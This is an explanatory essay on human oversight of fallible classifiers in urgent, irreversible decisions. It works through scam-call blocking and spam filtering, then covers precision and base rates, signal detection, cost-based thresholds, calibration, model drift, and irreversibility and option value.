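# Human final authority over fallible classifiers in live, irreversible decisions

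## The classifier, the person and the action

Many organisations use a computer program to tell harmful cases from harmless ones and have a person make the final decision about what to do. Banks work this way with suspicious payments, phone companies with suspected scam calls, and armed forces with unidentified aircraft. Both the program and the person make mistakes, and these matter far more when the decision has to be made within seconds or minutes and nobody can undo it than when there is plenty of time and a wrong decision is easy to reverse.

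A hospital trying to reach a patient can run into either situation. Suppose it sends an email offering an earlier appointment, and the mail filter moves the message to the spam folder. The patient finds it that evening, or two days later, and moves it back to the inbox. In Outlook this takes one click on "Not Junk", according to LSU Health's *Legitimate Email in the Junk Email Folder*, and the program uses such corrections when it sorts later mail.

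Errors of this sort can affect a very large number of emails without destroying them. In June 2023 a fault sent more than 2.5 million legitimate external emails to junk folders in the English health service's mail system, where staff could still find them, according to Sandwell and West Birmingham NHS Trust's *Are any of your emails being directed to your junk folder?* (2023). The University of East Anglia had about 57,000 emails wrongly quarantined in a similar incident. None was permanently deleted, and IT staff had restored about 30,000 by the time UEA published *Missing emails*. A delayed email can still do harm, and NHSmail's *Junk Mail Guidance Update* advises health staff to monitor their junk folders, partly because doing so could reduce clinical incidents.

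Now suppose the hospital phones instead, and the phone network wrongly blocks the call as a scam. Depending on the phone company, the call may go to voicemail, ring once or leave no sign, according to consumer guidance from the City of Hillsboro in Oregon. If it leaves no sign, the patient has no folder to check and no reason to look. The hospital can ring again, but the network may well block the second call for the same reason. For a few patients, one missed call could do great harm. Transplant Living's *Receiving "the call"* advises people awaiting an organ to answer the phone day and night, because they have limited time to get to the hospital after an offer.

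The blocked hospital call is an invented example, but similar cases have occurred. Some British general practices could not reach patients with BT landlines because the Call Protect service blocked their calls and prompted them to leave a message. Londonwide LMCs' *Contacting patients with BT phone lines and Call Protect* adds that patients might not know the message existed or how to retrieve it. Herald.Wales reported that some phones in north Wales showed a hospital's genuine booking line as "suspected spam". The network had only labelled these calls, and the worry was that patients would not answer them.

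In the two hospital cases, the email is stored and can still be read later, but the call is lost. A blocked call that reaches voicemail falls somewhere in between. We need a fuller comparison of stored mail and live calls to explain this difference and how much follows from it.

### From input to consequence

Both systems follow the same chain: input, score, threshold, flag, person, action, consequence. A program called a **classifier** handles the first part of the chain. It gives each case a score for belonging to a class, such as "scam". When the score passes a **threshold**, which somebody has to choose, the system flags the case or acts on it.

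One input for classifying a phone call is the recent behaviour of the calling number. The British mobile operator O2 uses software from Hiya that analyses this behaviour in real time and warns customers before they pick up. It was flagging more than 50 million calls a month by early 2025, according to ISPreview's *O2 UK's AI Flags 50 Million Suspected SPAM and Scam Calls* (2025). That figure does not show how many of the flagged calls were scams.

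The *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, describes a further input available to American phone companies. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches an encrypted statement of how well it knows the caller. Grade A means that it can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. Grade B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the link. Grade C means only that the call entered its network from somewhere else. Companies that carry the call later can use the grade in their scoring. The scheme works only on networks that use internet protocol, and parts of the American network still do not, so many calls arrive without a grade and the classifier has less information for scoring them.

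After the classifier flags a call, the phone company can block it or label it. A label such as "Scam likely" lets the person being called decide whether to pick up, but a block does not. The trade association USTelecom acknowledges in its *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* that mistaken blocks and mistaken labels may both harm legitimate callers. The consequence then depends on whether the caller was honest, which nobody could be sure of when the phone rang.

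### Four outcomes

A case is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Classifier flags the case | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is harmful** | True positive (a hit) | False negative (a miss) |
| **Case is harmless** | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

A **false positive** is a harmless case that the classifier flags, such as the hospital's email or its call. A **false negative** is a harmful case that it fails to flag. Three proportions describe how often these things happen:

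- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags: hits ÷ (hits + misses).
- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful: (hits + misses) ÷ all cases.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags nine scams out of ten, but a customer can't work out from that number alone how likely a flagged call is to be a scam. That probability is the precision, and it also depends on the base rate and on how often the classifier flags honest callers. When scams are rare, precision can be surprisingly low.

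### Why the errors remain

Engineers would find it difficult to remove the classifier's errors so that no person had to be involved, as ten invented calls show. Five are scams, and the classifier gives them scores of 95, 90, 80, 65 and 40. The other five are genuine, with scores of 70, 45, 30, 20 and 10. The genuine call that scores 70 comes from the hospital, which dials hundreds of different numbers from one line every morning, as a scam operation does.

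With the threshold at 75, the classifier flags three of the five scams and no genuine calls, so its precision is 100% and its sensitivity is 60%. If the phone company lowers the threshold to 60, the classifier catches a fourth scam but also flags the hospital, and both figures become 80%. At 35, it flags all five scams and two genuine calls, so sensitivity rises to 100% and precision falls to about 71%. No threshold gets all ten calls right, because the hospital scores higher than two of the scams.

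A better classifier or better input can reduce both misses and false alarms by pushing the scores of harmful and harmless cases further apart. But once the company has the best classifier it can get, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

Some overlap is likely to remain however much the classifier improves. It has no direct information about the caller's intention, and two callers with opposite intentions can leave much the same trace on a network. Scammers also work to increase the overlap. They learned to fake the number shown on the screen, and the American grading scheme is a response to that. Grade A is good evidence that the number is not fake, but as the FCC points out, checking the number often does not reveal who is calling.

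In some cases the overlap nearly disappears. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), adopted in February 2025, requires all American phone companies to block calls from numbers on a "do-not-originate" list. The list may include invalid, unallocated or unused numbers, as well as numbers whose holders have asked for blocking, for instance because the line only receives calls. No honest caller has a reason to call from such a number, so a person has little to judge. Mistakes are still possible, because an unused number can come into use on any day and companies have to keep their lists current.

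The regulator permits companies to block calls based on a classifier's analysis but does not require it. A company that does so must notify the caller at once, but the regulator does not require the same notice for calls blocked using the list. This seems sensible, because blocking based on a classifier is more likely to be wrong, and the notice makes errors visible.

### Where the person can stand

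A person can intervene before, during or after the action. O2's customers can intervene before it, because they see the warning while the phone rings and decide whether to answer. This is a good position in principle, but its value depends on what they can find out in those few seconds, and a label without the caller's name gives them little information.

A driver who supervises a semi-autonomous car has to notice and correct errors while the car is moving. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites this case. The EDPS argues that human judgment can help in such situations only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that lets them intervene.

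A person who checks a junk folder or disputes a blocked call reviews the classifier's decision only after it has taken effect. This works tolerably well for mail, but disputing a blocked call can only help the next one. Since 25 March 2026, FCC rules have required American phone companies to use a "Network Blocked" notice, with contact details for complaints, to tell callers they were blocked. Before that, the calling-software firm TCN told the FCC that diagnosing one wrongful block and opening a complaint took 10 to 20 hours of investigation and outreach. TCN had an interest in a stricter rule, so its estimate may be high.

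Private customers can fare worse. In WCPO's *Batavia couple can't call landlines after switching to T-Mobile*, an Ohio man said his calls ended as soon as he made them because another network had marked his number as spam. He worried that a call on behalf of his wife, who has a medical condition, would not go through. After three months, each company still blamed the other. Both said they were looking into it, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

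Engineers have names for some of these positions. A human "in the loop" takes an active part in the system's operation, a human "on the loop" supervises and intervenes when necessary, and a system with the human "out of the loop" runs on its own. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, find these terms too coarse and sort systems by what the person's input can change. Their example is a route planner. If it offers one route that the driver can only accept or ignore, they call the arrangement trivial monitoring. If it offers several and the driver picks one, they call the choice an endpoint action. If the driver first states the purpose of the trip and the planner then asks questions, such as when the driver has to arrive and who else is coming, they call it involved interaction.

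Of these, Chiodo and colleagues see the most potential for safety in involved interaction, because the person has more chances to spot a problem before the result is final. Their argument is reasonable when there is time for a conversation, but a person with eight seconds to decide may only have time for one word, often "stop". Their scheme calls this role "trivial" in a computational sense, meaning that the person can prevent the result but not otherwise change it. They acknowledge that a person in this role may be crucial to safety, and a missile launch is a clear example.

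### Final authority

**Final authority** is the power to decide what happens when the person and the machine disagree. It can take the form of approval in advance or a veto. A person can have a role in the decision, such as giving advice, without having final authority.

For the British school exams of 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the case to argue that people who oversee a system cannot always overrule it. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. The person may lack the time, information or confidence to disagree, and may also be wrong.

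The case for a human final say has to be made separately for each setting. The evidence comes from fields whose researchers rarely compare findings: telephone fraud, payments, emergency dispatch, aviation, air defence, school security and, most recently, AI agents that run commands on a computer. Three questions apply to all of them. When does a person's final say reduce harm? What changes when nobody can reverse the decision? What do people lose when they have to judge an exchange that is still going on?

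## Error rates, rare events and where to set the threshold

Suppose a phone network carries 100,000 calls in a morning and 100 of them are scams, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The network's classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a **false positive rate** of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of harmless calls. Although both figures look good, most of the calls it flags will be harmless.

The classifier flags 95 of the 100 scams. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest calls, or 999. Of the 1,094 flagged calls, 95 are scams, so precision is about 8.7%. If the network cut off every flagged call, it would disconnect more than ten honest callers for each scammer.

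The false positive rate is the share of honest calls that are flagged, but people often misread it as the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the false positive rate is 1%, but about 91% of the flags are wrong because there are 999 honest calls for every scam.

### Which figure matters most

The table changes one figure at a time and then two together.

| | Scams flagged | Honest calls flagged | Precision |
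|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Base rate of 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% and base rate of 1 in 100 | 950 | 99 | 91% |

Perfect sensitivity barely helps. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth helps a great deal, and a tenfold rise in the base rate has almost the same effect. The reason is easier to see in odds:

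odds that a flagged case is harmful = (harmful cases ÷ harmless cases) × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

Dividing the false positive rate by ten makes the odds that an alarm is correct ten times as high. Raising sensitivity from 95% to its maximum of 100% increases those odds by only about 5%.

If a phone company doesn't score calls from numbers in the customer's address book, scams will probably make up a larger share of the calls it does score. But it will miss any scammer who fakes one of those numbers.

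The same arithmetic can change which classifier is better to use. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. This reverses their ranking in the paper's main comparison. The paper recommends that practitioners derive thresholds from their own base rate.

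*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examines devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers had already built alarms with high detection rates and low false alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would be true. Drivers also dislike false warnings, so an alarm with low error rates may still be of little use in practice.

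The need to warn early makes this worse. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may have made a mistake, or the hazard may disappear by itself.

### Ability and willingness

**Signal detection theory**, a framework for studying how people and machines distinguish signal from noise, treats the ability to discriminate and the willingness to say "yes" as separate quantities.

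In its simplest version, the scores of harmless and harmful cases form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, counted in standard deviations, measures ability and goes by the name d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold measures willingness. An analyst can calculate d′ from the two rates:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. For the phone network, d′ is 1.64 − (−2.33), or about 3.97.

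Suppose the company raises the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1%. Since d′ stays at 3.97, sensitivity falls to about 81%. The network flags 81 scams and 100 honest calls, so precision rises to about 45%, but 14 more scams get through. To reach that false positive rate and still catch 95 scams, as in the table, the company would need a classifier with a d′ of about 4.7.

The theory also applies to people, and it can affect how we interpret a result. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants judged whether voice recordings were genuine. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a 2021 baseline. Their accuracy on genuine recordings fell much further, from 72.7% to 64.1%, which the paper interprets as growing scepticism towards recorded speech.

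Scepticism can't be the whole explanation. If listeners had merely become readier to call a recording fake, they would have caught more fakes, about 80% on the simple bell-curve model, but they caught slightly fewer. On the same model, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so the listeners also became worse at telling real recordings from fakes, perhaps because the fakes had improved. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the model's assumption of equal bell curves may not hold for these listeners.

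Researchers often summarise a classifier's ability with the **AUC**, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten invented calls in the previous section form 25 possible pairs of one scam and one harmless call. The scam scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88.

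The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a classifier can have a high AUC and very low precision. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) demonstrates this on artificial data with a class ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looks excellent, but precision is so low that the classifier would be impractical for many security tasks.

### What the two errors cost

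Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not only on the classifier's ability. Let p be the probability that a particular call is a scam, C_FP the harm from a false positive and C_FN the harm from a false negative, and assume that correct decisions do no harm.

If the system acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

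(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore the system should act when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose that missing a scam call or a fraudulent email does 20 units of harm. Cutting off an honest call does 10, because the caller may never get through. Moving an honest email to the junk folder does 1, because the recipient can retrieve it. The threshold is then 10 ÷ 30, or 1/3, for calls and 1 ÷ 21, or slightly under 5%, for email. The mail filter can reasonably act at one-seventh of the probability the phone network needs, even though a miss is equally harmful in both cases.

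When false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) gives this value for a system that aims to get as many decisions right as possible.

With these costs, the phone network should not cut off all of its 1,094 flagged calls, because their average scam probability is 8.7%, far below the threshold of 1/3. A wrong warning label might cost only 1, which would lower the threshold to 1/21. The average is above that, so labelling all the calls seems worthwhile.

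But people sometimes ignore warnings. If a label prevents only half of the harm from scams, it saves 10 units per scam instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9.1%. Labelling every flagged call is then no longer quite worth it. C_FN should therefore count only the harm that the action would prevent. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) similarly argues that even perfect detection of fake voices and video in live calls fails to prevent deception if the intervention comes too late or the recipient disregards it.

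The rule covers a choice between acting now and not acting at all. It leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence and the option of using two thresholds, with the cases between them sent to a person.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The cost rule requires a probability, but many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities and aren't. A score is **calibrated** if it matches how often cases with that score turn out to be harmful. For example, 30% of calls that score 0.3 should be scams. An operator can check this by grouping past cases by score and calculating the share in each group that were harmful.

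A classifier can rank cases well without being calibrated. If an engineer halves every score, the order of the cases and the AUC stay the same. But a call with a true scam probability of 40% now scores 0.2, and a system with a threshold of 1/3 lets it through.

A change in the base rate can do far more damage. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of scams and honest calls, and its scores are calibrated for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the call is a scam. On the phone network, honest calls outnumber scams by 999 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. If nobody corrects the scores, the network will cut off callers who are almost certainly honest while appearing to follow the cost rule.

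The correction is simple when the operator knows the real base rate. It is harder when scams are rare, because the operator needs a great many calls to check whether those that score 0.3 are scams 30% of the time. Blocking also makes this check harder because the operator may never learn whether a blocked call was a scam.

### From the test to the field

So far the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate have been fixed numbers. In practice developers measure them on a test set, and real traffic differs from the test set in several ways.

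Test sets usually contain a different mix of cases from deployment. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) tested a phone-scam detector on 160 scam calls and 160 legitimate ones, a balance unlikely on any phone network. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake image detectors, uses a collection that is 79% fake by design. A program that called every image fake would be right 79% of the time without being able to tell fake images from real ones. The paper warns readers not to treat its scores as estimates of accuracy in deployment.

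Developers can also make a test too easy by accident. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that each had at least three of ten common pitfalls. One pitfall is choosing the threshold using the test data. The developer then reports results for a threshold that suits those cases, and an operator may be unable to find one that works as well on live traffic.

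The telephone greatly affects how well voice detectors work. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, 80 participants role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre. Detectors trained only on the usual research datasets did much worse on these calls than on standard tests. Training on fakes that had passed through a phone line helped considerably. With that training, the best system overall caught 88.2% of fake voices fed directly into the call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, at a false positive rate of 1%. The calls were staged, so the figures for real fraud could be different.

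*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected suspected fakes that people had come across online in 2024. Three freely available audio detectors had AUCs of 0.99 or 1.00 on the datasets in their original publications. On the new collection, their AUCs were 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. The collection is probably harder than average, because users tended to submit recordings they couldn't judge for themselves.

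Further training on part of the collection recovered much of the loss, and the same three detectors reached AUCs between 0.88 and 0.92 on the rest. The best commercial audio detector had an accuracy of 89%, although this may be too high, since the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 for a newer system on the collection's images, where the freely available detectors of 2024 had scored between 0.52 and 0.56. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* had an accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 95.5% in 2021. A large fall in accuracy is therefore common but not inevitable, and recent, realistic training data seems to be the main protection.

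### Decay and adaptation

A classifier that works well at first can become less accurate over time. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) trained a program to recognise phishing web addresses. Trained and tested on data from 2016, it caught 86.3% of phishing addresses and had a false positive rate of 10.8%. On addresses from 2024, the 2016 version caught only 56.9% and had a false positive rate of 19.3%.

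Moving the threshold could not have fixed this, because misses and false alarms both increased. The signal detection measure d′, which describes how well a classifier separates phishing from legitimate addresses, fell from about 2.3 to 1.0. Some of the fall may reflect differences between data sources rather than changes in phishing. Fernando and Komninos also tried comparing each new address with known examples. This raised detection on the 2024 data to 74.1% and lowered the false positive rate to 10.3%, recovering part of the loss without retraining on 2024 data.

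A payment fraud detector showed a similar decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four time windows. Retraining kept the score somewhat higher but did not stop the decline. The steepest drop came as the share of fraudulent transactions fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. That change would reduce precision by about a tenth at most, so the lower base rate probably explains only a small part of the overall loss.

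Fraudsters and spammers have a reason to cause this kind of decay. When a filter blocks one approach, they either give up or try something else, and they keep using whatever gets through. The harmful cases that remain are increasingly the ones the classifier scores low. This can happen even if none of the fraudsters or spammers understand how the classifier works.

The operator may not notice for months that a classifier's performance has declined. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes how the payment company Stripe watches for a failing fraud model using signals such as customer disputes, and reports that some of these signals take 120 days or more to arrive. Many operators therefore monitor whether the incoming data has changed, but according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), measures of such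 change correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance.

*SR-Fraud* (2026), a study of payment fraud detection on real company data, does not give the base rate of fraud in production because company policy forbids it. Without that number, a reader can't work out how many of the system's alerts would be false.

### Can such costs share a scale?

Many people will object to the cost rule. A wrongly blocked call might cause a patient to miss a transplant, and a missed scam might lose a pensioner her savings. Expressing these losses in the same units seems wrong, or even meaningless. The losses also fall on different people, and the phone company that sets the threshold bears neither.

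This objection is right that the losses are hard to compare, but a company that sets a threshold compares them implicitly. Any threshold t on a calibrated score implies that a miss is (1 − t) ÷ t times as bad as a false alarm. A company that blocks calls at a probability of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. At 0.9, it treats a wrongly blocked call as nine times as bad as a missed scam. Someone who thinks no amount of fraud could justify blocking one honest call is choosing a threshold of 1, which means blocking only calls that are certain to be scams. If the scores are uncalibrated, the company still makes a trade-off, but nobody knows what it is.

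Choosing the threshold with a technical measure such as F1 does not help either. Muric and Minton note that the threshold giving the highest F1 score equals half of that score. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, which implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the best achievable F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad. The second threshold implies a lower relative value for an honest call only because the classifier is worse.

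The company therefore has to choose whether to state the ratio. It has good reasons to do so, because customers, regulators and hospitals can then dispute the ratio and ask for a different one for certain calls. A single ratio for all calls is crude, since losing a call from a transplant centre is much worse than losing one from a market researcher.

People also don't have to agree on an exact number. Suppose some think a missed scam is 5 times as bad as a blocked honest call and others think it is 20 times as bad. Their thresholds are 1/6 and 1/21. Both groups would block a call with a 30% probability of being a scam and let through one with a 2% probability. They disagree only about calls with a probability between roughly 5% and 17%.

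## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The previous section's rule for weighing errors treated a wrongly blocked call as ten times as bad as an email wrongly filed as junk, because the recipient can retrieve the email.

An **irreversible decision** is one whose effects nobody can undo, except perhaps at a cost close to the original loss. Few decisions are completely reversible or completely irreversible, so it helps to ask how much of the loss someone can restore, what that would cost and how long it remains possible. For a repair that starts at a given time, one fraction combines the amount and the cost:

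degree of irreversibility = (loss that remains after the repair + cost of the repair) ÷ original loss

If a wrongly blocked payment costs a customer £100 and the bank can put everything right with £5 of staff time, the degree of irreversibility is 0.05. It never exceeds 1, because nobody has to attempt a repair that costs more than it restores. The degree usually rises over time and can jump at a deadline.

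Some effects also fade without anyone reversing them. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* counts both how much an effect would fade by itself and how much people could reverse it if they tried. For example, a phone number's bad reputation may fade as honest calls accumulate, but a deleted email does not come back by itself.

The definition used here is both descriptive and evaluative, because the fraction depends on a judgment about what counts as a loss and whether a replacement makes up for it. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

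### Severity, uncertainty and urgency

Irreversibility is different from seriousness, although people often call a decision irreversible when they mean that it is serious. If a company loses £1 million to fraud and gets all of it back a week later, the loss was serious but largely reversible. Deleting the only photo of a picnic causes a small, permanent loss.

Irreversibility is also different from uncertainty. A driver choosing between two unfamiliar roads may not know which is right, but can turn back. Amputating a leg is permanent even if the surgeon is certain that the operation is necessary.

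Urgency is also separate from irreversibility. A hotel guest has to decide quickly whether to take a discount that ends at midnight, even if they can cancel for free. A tattoo is close to permanent, but the customer can take years to decide.

### Four tests of the definition

Suppose an employee deletes a file that the company backed up the night before. In a few minutes, a technician can restore everything except the changes made since the backup, so the degree of irreversibility is close to 0. If the company overwrites its backups after 30 days and nobody notices the deletion until day 31, the degree is close to 1.

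An instant bank transfer to a fraudster is hard to undo, because the fraudster can move the money on within minutes. The bank may refund the customer, which makes the transfer reversible for the customer but leaves the bank with the loss. Reversibility therefore depends on whose loss is being considered, and also on who can reverse the decision. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) calls a state irreversible if a robot needs outside help to recover from it, as when its arm has pushed an object off a table, even though a person can usually put the object back in seconds.

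The harm from missing a hospital's call varies widely with the call's purpose. Little is lost if the call was about a routine appointment, because the hospital can ring again tomorrow, but an organ offer may be gone within hours. The classifier gives both calls the same score if they come from the same line, and it has no information about which could wait.

The hardest of the four cases is a wrongful armed police stop that ends without injury. The officers can release the person after ten minutes, apologise and correct their records, but they can't take away the fear, and the person may take years to trust the police again. So even the actual outcome is partly irreversible.

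The decision to send armed officers was also more dangerous than this outcome suggests, because somebody could have died. When the officers set out, that possibility mattered as much as the stop that followed. Most such decisions end without injury, so an organisation that judges its procedures only by what happened will underestimate how irreversible these decisions are.

### When doing nothing is also irreversible

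A wrong block and a missed scam can both do permanent harm, because it may be impossible to recover a lost transplant or stolen savings.

Environmental policy has the same structure. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that power companies can't recover the money they spend on expensive, government-required filters if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than expected, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution may do permanent damage in the meantime, which is a reason to act now. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, and Pindyck explains that leaving them out biases it in opposite directions. Their importance depends on how great the uncertainty is and how quickly it will shrink.

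Doing nothing when in doubt is cautious only if it keeps the choice open. A landowner who leaves a forest standing can still cut it down next year. But a ship's captain who holds fire against an approaching aircraft may have no later chance to defend the ship, and if the aircraft is an airliner, shooting it down can't be undone either.

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which might be a moral reason for inaction. The phone company itself does the harm if it cuts off a patient, whereas a scammer does the harm when the company lets a scam through. This difference may justify giving more weight to a wrong block, which the cost rule allows, but the stolen savings are still just as hard to recover.

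### The option-value argument

Economists have a general argument for delaying irreversible decisions. It belongs to the literature on the future opportunities that people give up when they make an irreversible investment, which is one of three separate literatures on irreversibility that *Irreversibility in Economics* (Perrings and Brock, 2009) describes.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the argument for the natural environment, and Claude Henry published a similar one in the same year. Suppose a government can preserve a piece of land or develop it. The argument has four premises:

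- The future benefits of development and preservation are uncertain.
- Development is irreversible, but preservation leaves development possible.
- The government is free to decide later.
- It will know more about the benefits by then.

The government should therefore not develop the land merely because the expected benefits slightly exceed the expected costs. Development also destroys the opportunity to use what the government will learn, and this opportunity has value.

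Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, states the argument for two periods. Let B₁(1) be the benefit in the first period if the government develops the land, and B₁(0) the benefit if it preserves it. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the corresponding benefits in the second period, where θ stands for whatever is still uncertain. E means the expected value, or average over the possibilities. Developing now is worth

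V(1) = B₁(1) + E(B₂(1, θ))

Preserving now and choosing again once θ is known is worth

V(0) = B₁(0) + E(max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)})

A planner who forgets about learning would choose the second-period use today, on the basis of averages, and would value preservation at

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E(B₂(0, θ)), E(B₂(1, θ))}

The difference V(0) − V*(0) is the **option value**. It can't be negative, because a planner who knows θ can always make the same choice as one who doesn't. It is positive if the information could change the decision. The argument does not require the planner to be risk-averse.

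Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) gave a general theory of such decisions in business investment. Fisher presents a simple version, illustrated here with invented numbers. A factory costs £1,000 to build and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for £100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to £150 or £50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

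A factory built today earns £100 this year and £100 a year on average after that. These earnings are worth £1,100 today, so building now makes an expected profit of £100. But if the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. The factory will then be worth £1,650 and make a profit of £650. The price has a one-half chance of rising, so waiting makes an expected profit of £325 next year, which is worth about £295 today. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

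### Block, pass or wait

Suppose a phone network estimates that a call has a 0.3 probability of being a scam. As before, a wrong block does 10 units of harm and a scam that gets through does 20. Blocking the call does 0.7 × 10 = 7 units of harm on average, and letting it through does 0.3 × 20 = 6. If these are the only choices, the network should let it through.

Now suppose the network can also wait for an answer that is certain to be right. The delay costs 1, for the reviewer's time and the inconvenience. The call continues in the meantime, and q is the chance that a scammer completes the harm before the answer arrives. Waiting then costs

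1 + 0.3 × 20 × q = 1 + 6q

| Chance that the harm is complete before the answer (q) | Block now | Let through | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |

Waiting is best if 1 + 6q is less than 6, which means q must be below 5/6. Even if scammers succeed four times out of five before the answer arrives, waiting is slightly better than letting the call through, because the network would have lost those four calls anyway and waiting saves the fifth. If the loss from delay were 3 instead of 1, the limit would fall to 1/2.

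The reviewer will also sometimes be wrong. If the reviewer correctly recognises 90% of scams and 90% of honest calls, waiting has an expected loss of 2.3 + 5.4q and is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.69. That is still a wide range, but a less accurate or slower reviewer would narrow it further.

These calculations assume that the caller stays connected while the network waits, but the network could instead put the caller on hold. A scammer can do no harm on hold, but an honest caller may hang up. If the chance of this is h, and losing the caller is as bad as a wrong block, the expected loss from waiting for a certain answer is 1 + 7h. The network should keep the call connected if 6q is less than 7h. Waiting is never neutral here, because the call has to be either connected or on hold in the meantime.

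Waiting is no longer worthwhile if the network can undo a wrong block at a cost of 1. The degree of irreversibility falls from 1 to 0.1, and blocking costs only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, while waiting costs at least 1 even if the scammer has no chance of success in the meantime. Email filters have roughly this advantage because users can recover wrongly blocked messages from the junk folder.

More generally, if r measures how irreversible a wrong block is, the loss from blocking is 7r, and blocking is better than waiting when 7r is less than 1 + 6q. A network can therefore justify a quick block either because the block is easy to reverse or because the scam would otherwise succeed quickly.

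A remedy only helps if people use it, though. Suppose half of the people affected by a wrong block never notice it. The average loss from a wrong block is then 5.5, and the expected loss from blocking is 3.85. Waiting until the answer is certain is again the better choice if q is below about 0.47.

### When waiting has no value

In the land example, preservation keeps both possibilities open, but during a live call the chance to prevent the harm disappears over time, and q measures how quickly. This is the main reason the option-value argument is weaker for live calls than for forests.

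The argument for waiting has no force if waiting brings no information. The OECD's account of option value treats the opportunity to learn as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the network waits and learns nothing, its best choice is still to let the call through, and the delay raises its total loss from 6 to 7. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's score may be in this position.

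The losses from waiting can also exceed the value of the information gained. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth. The same rule applies to the phone network.

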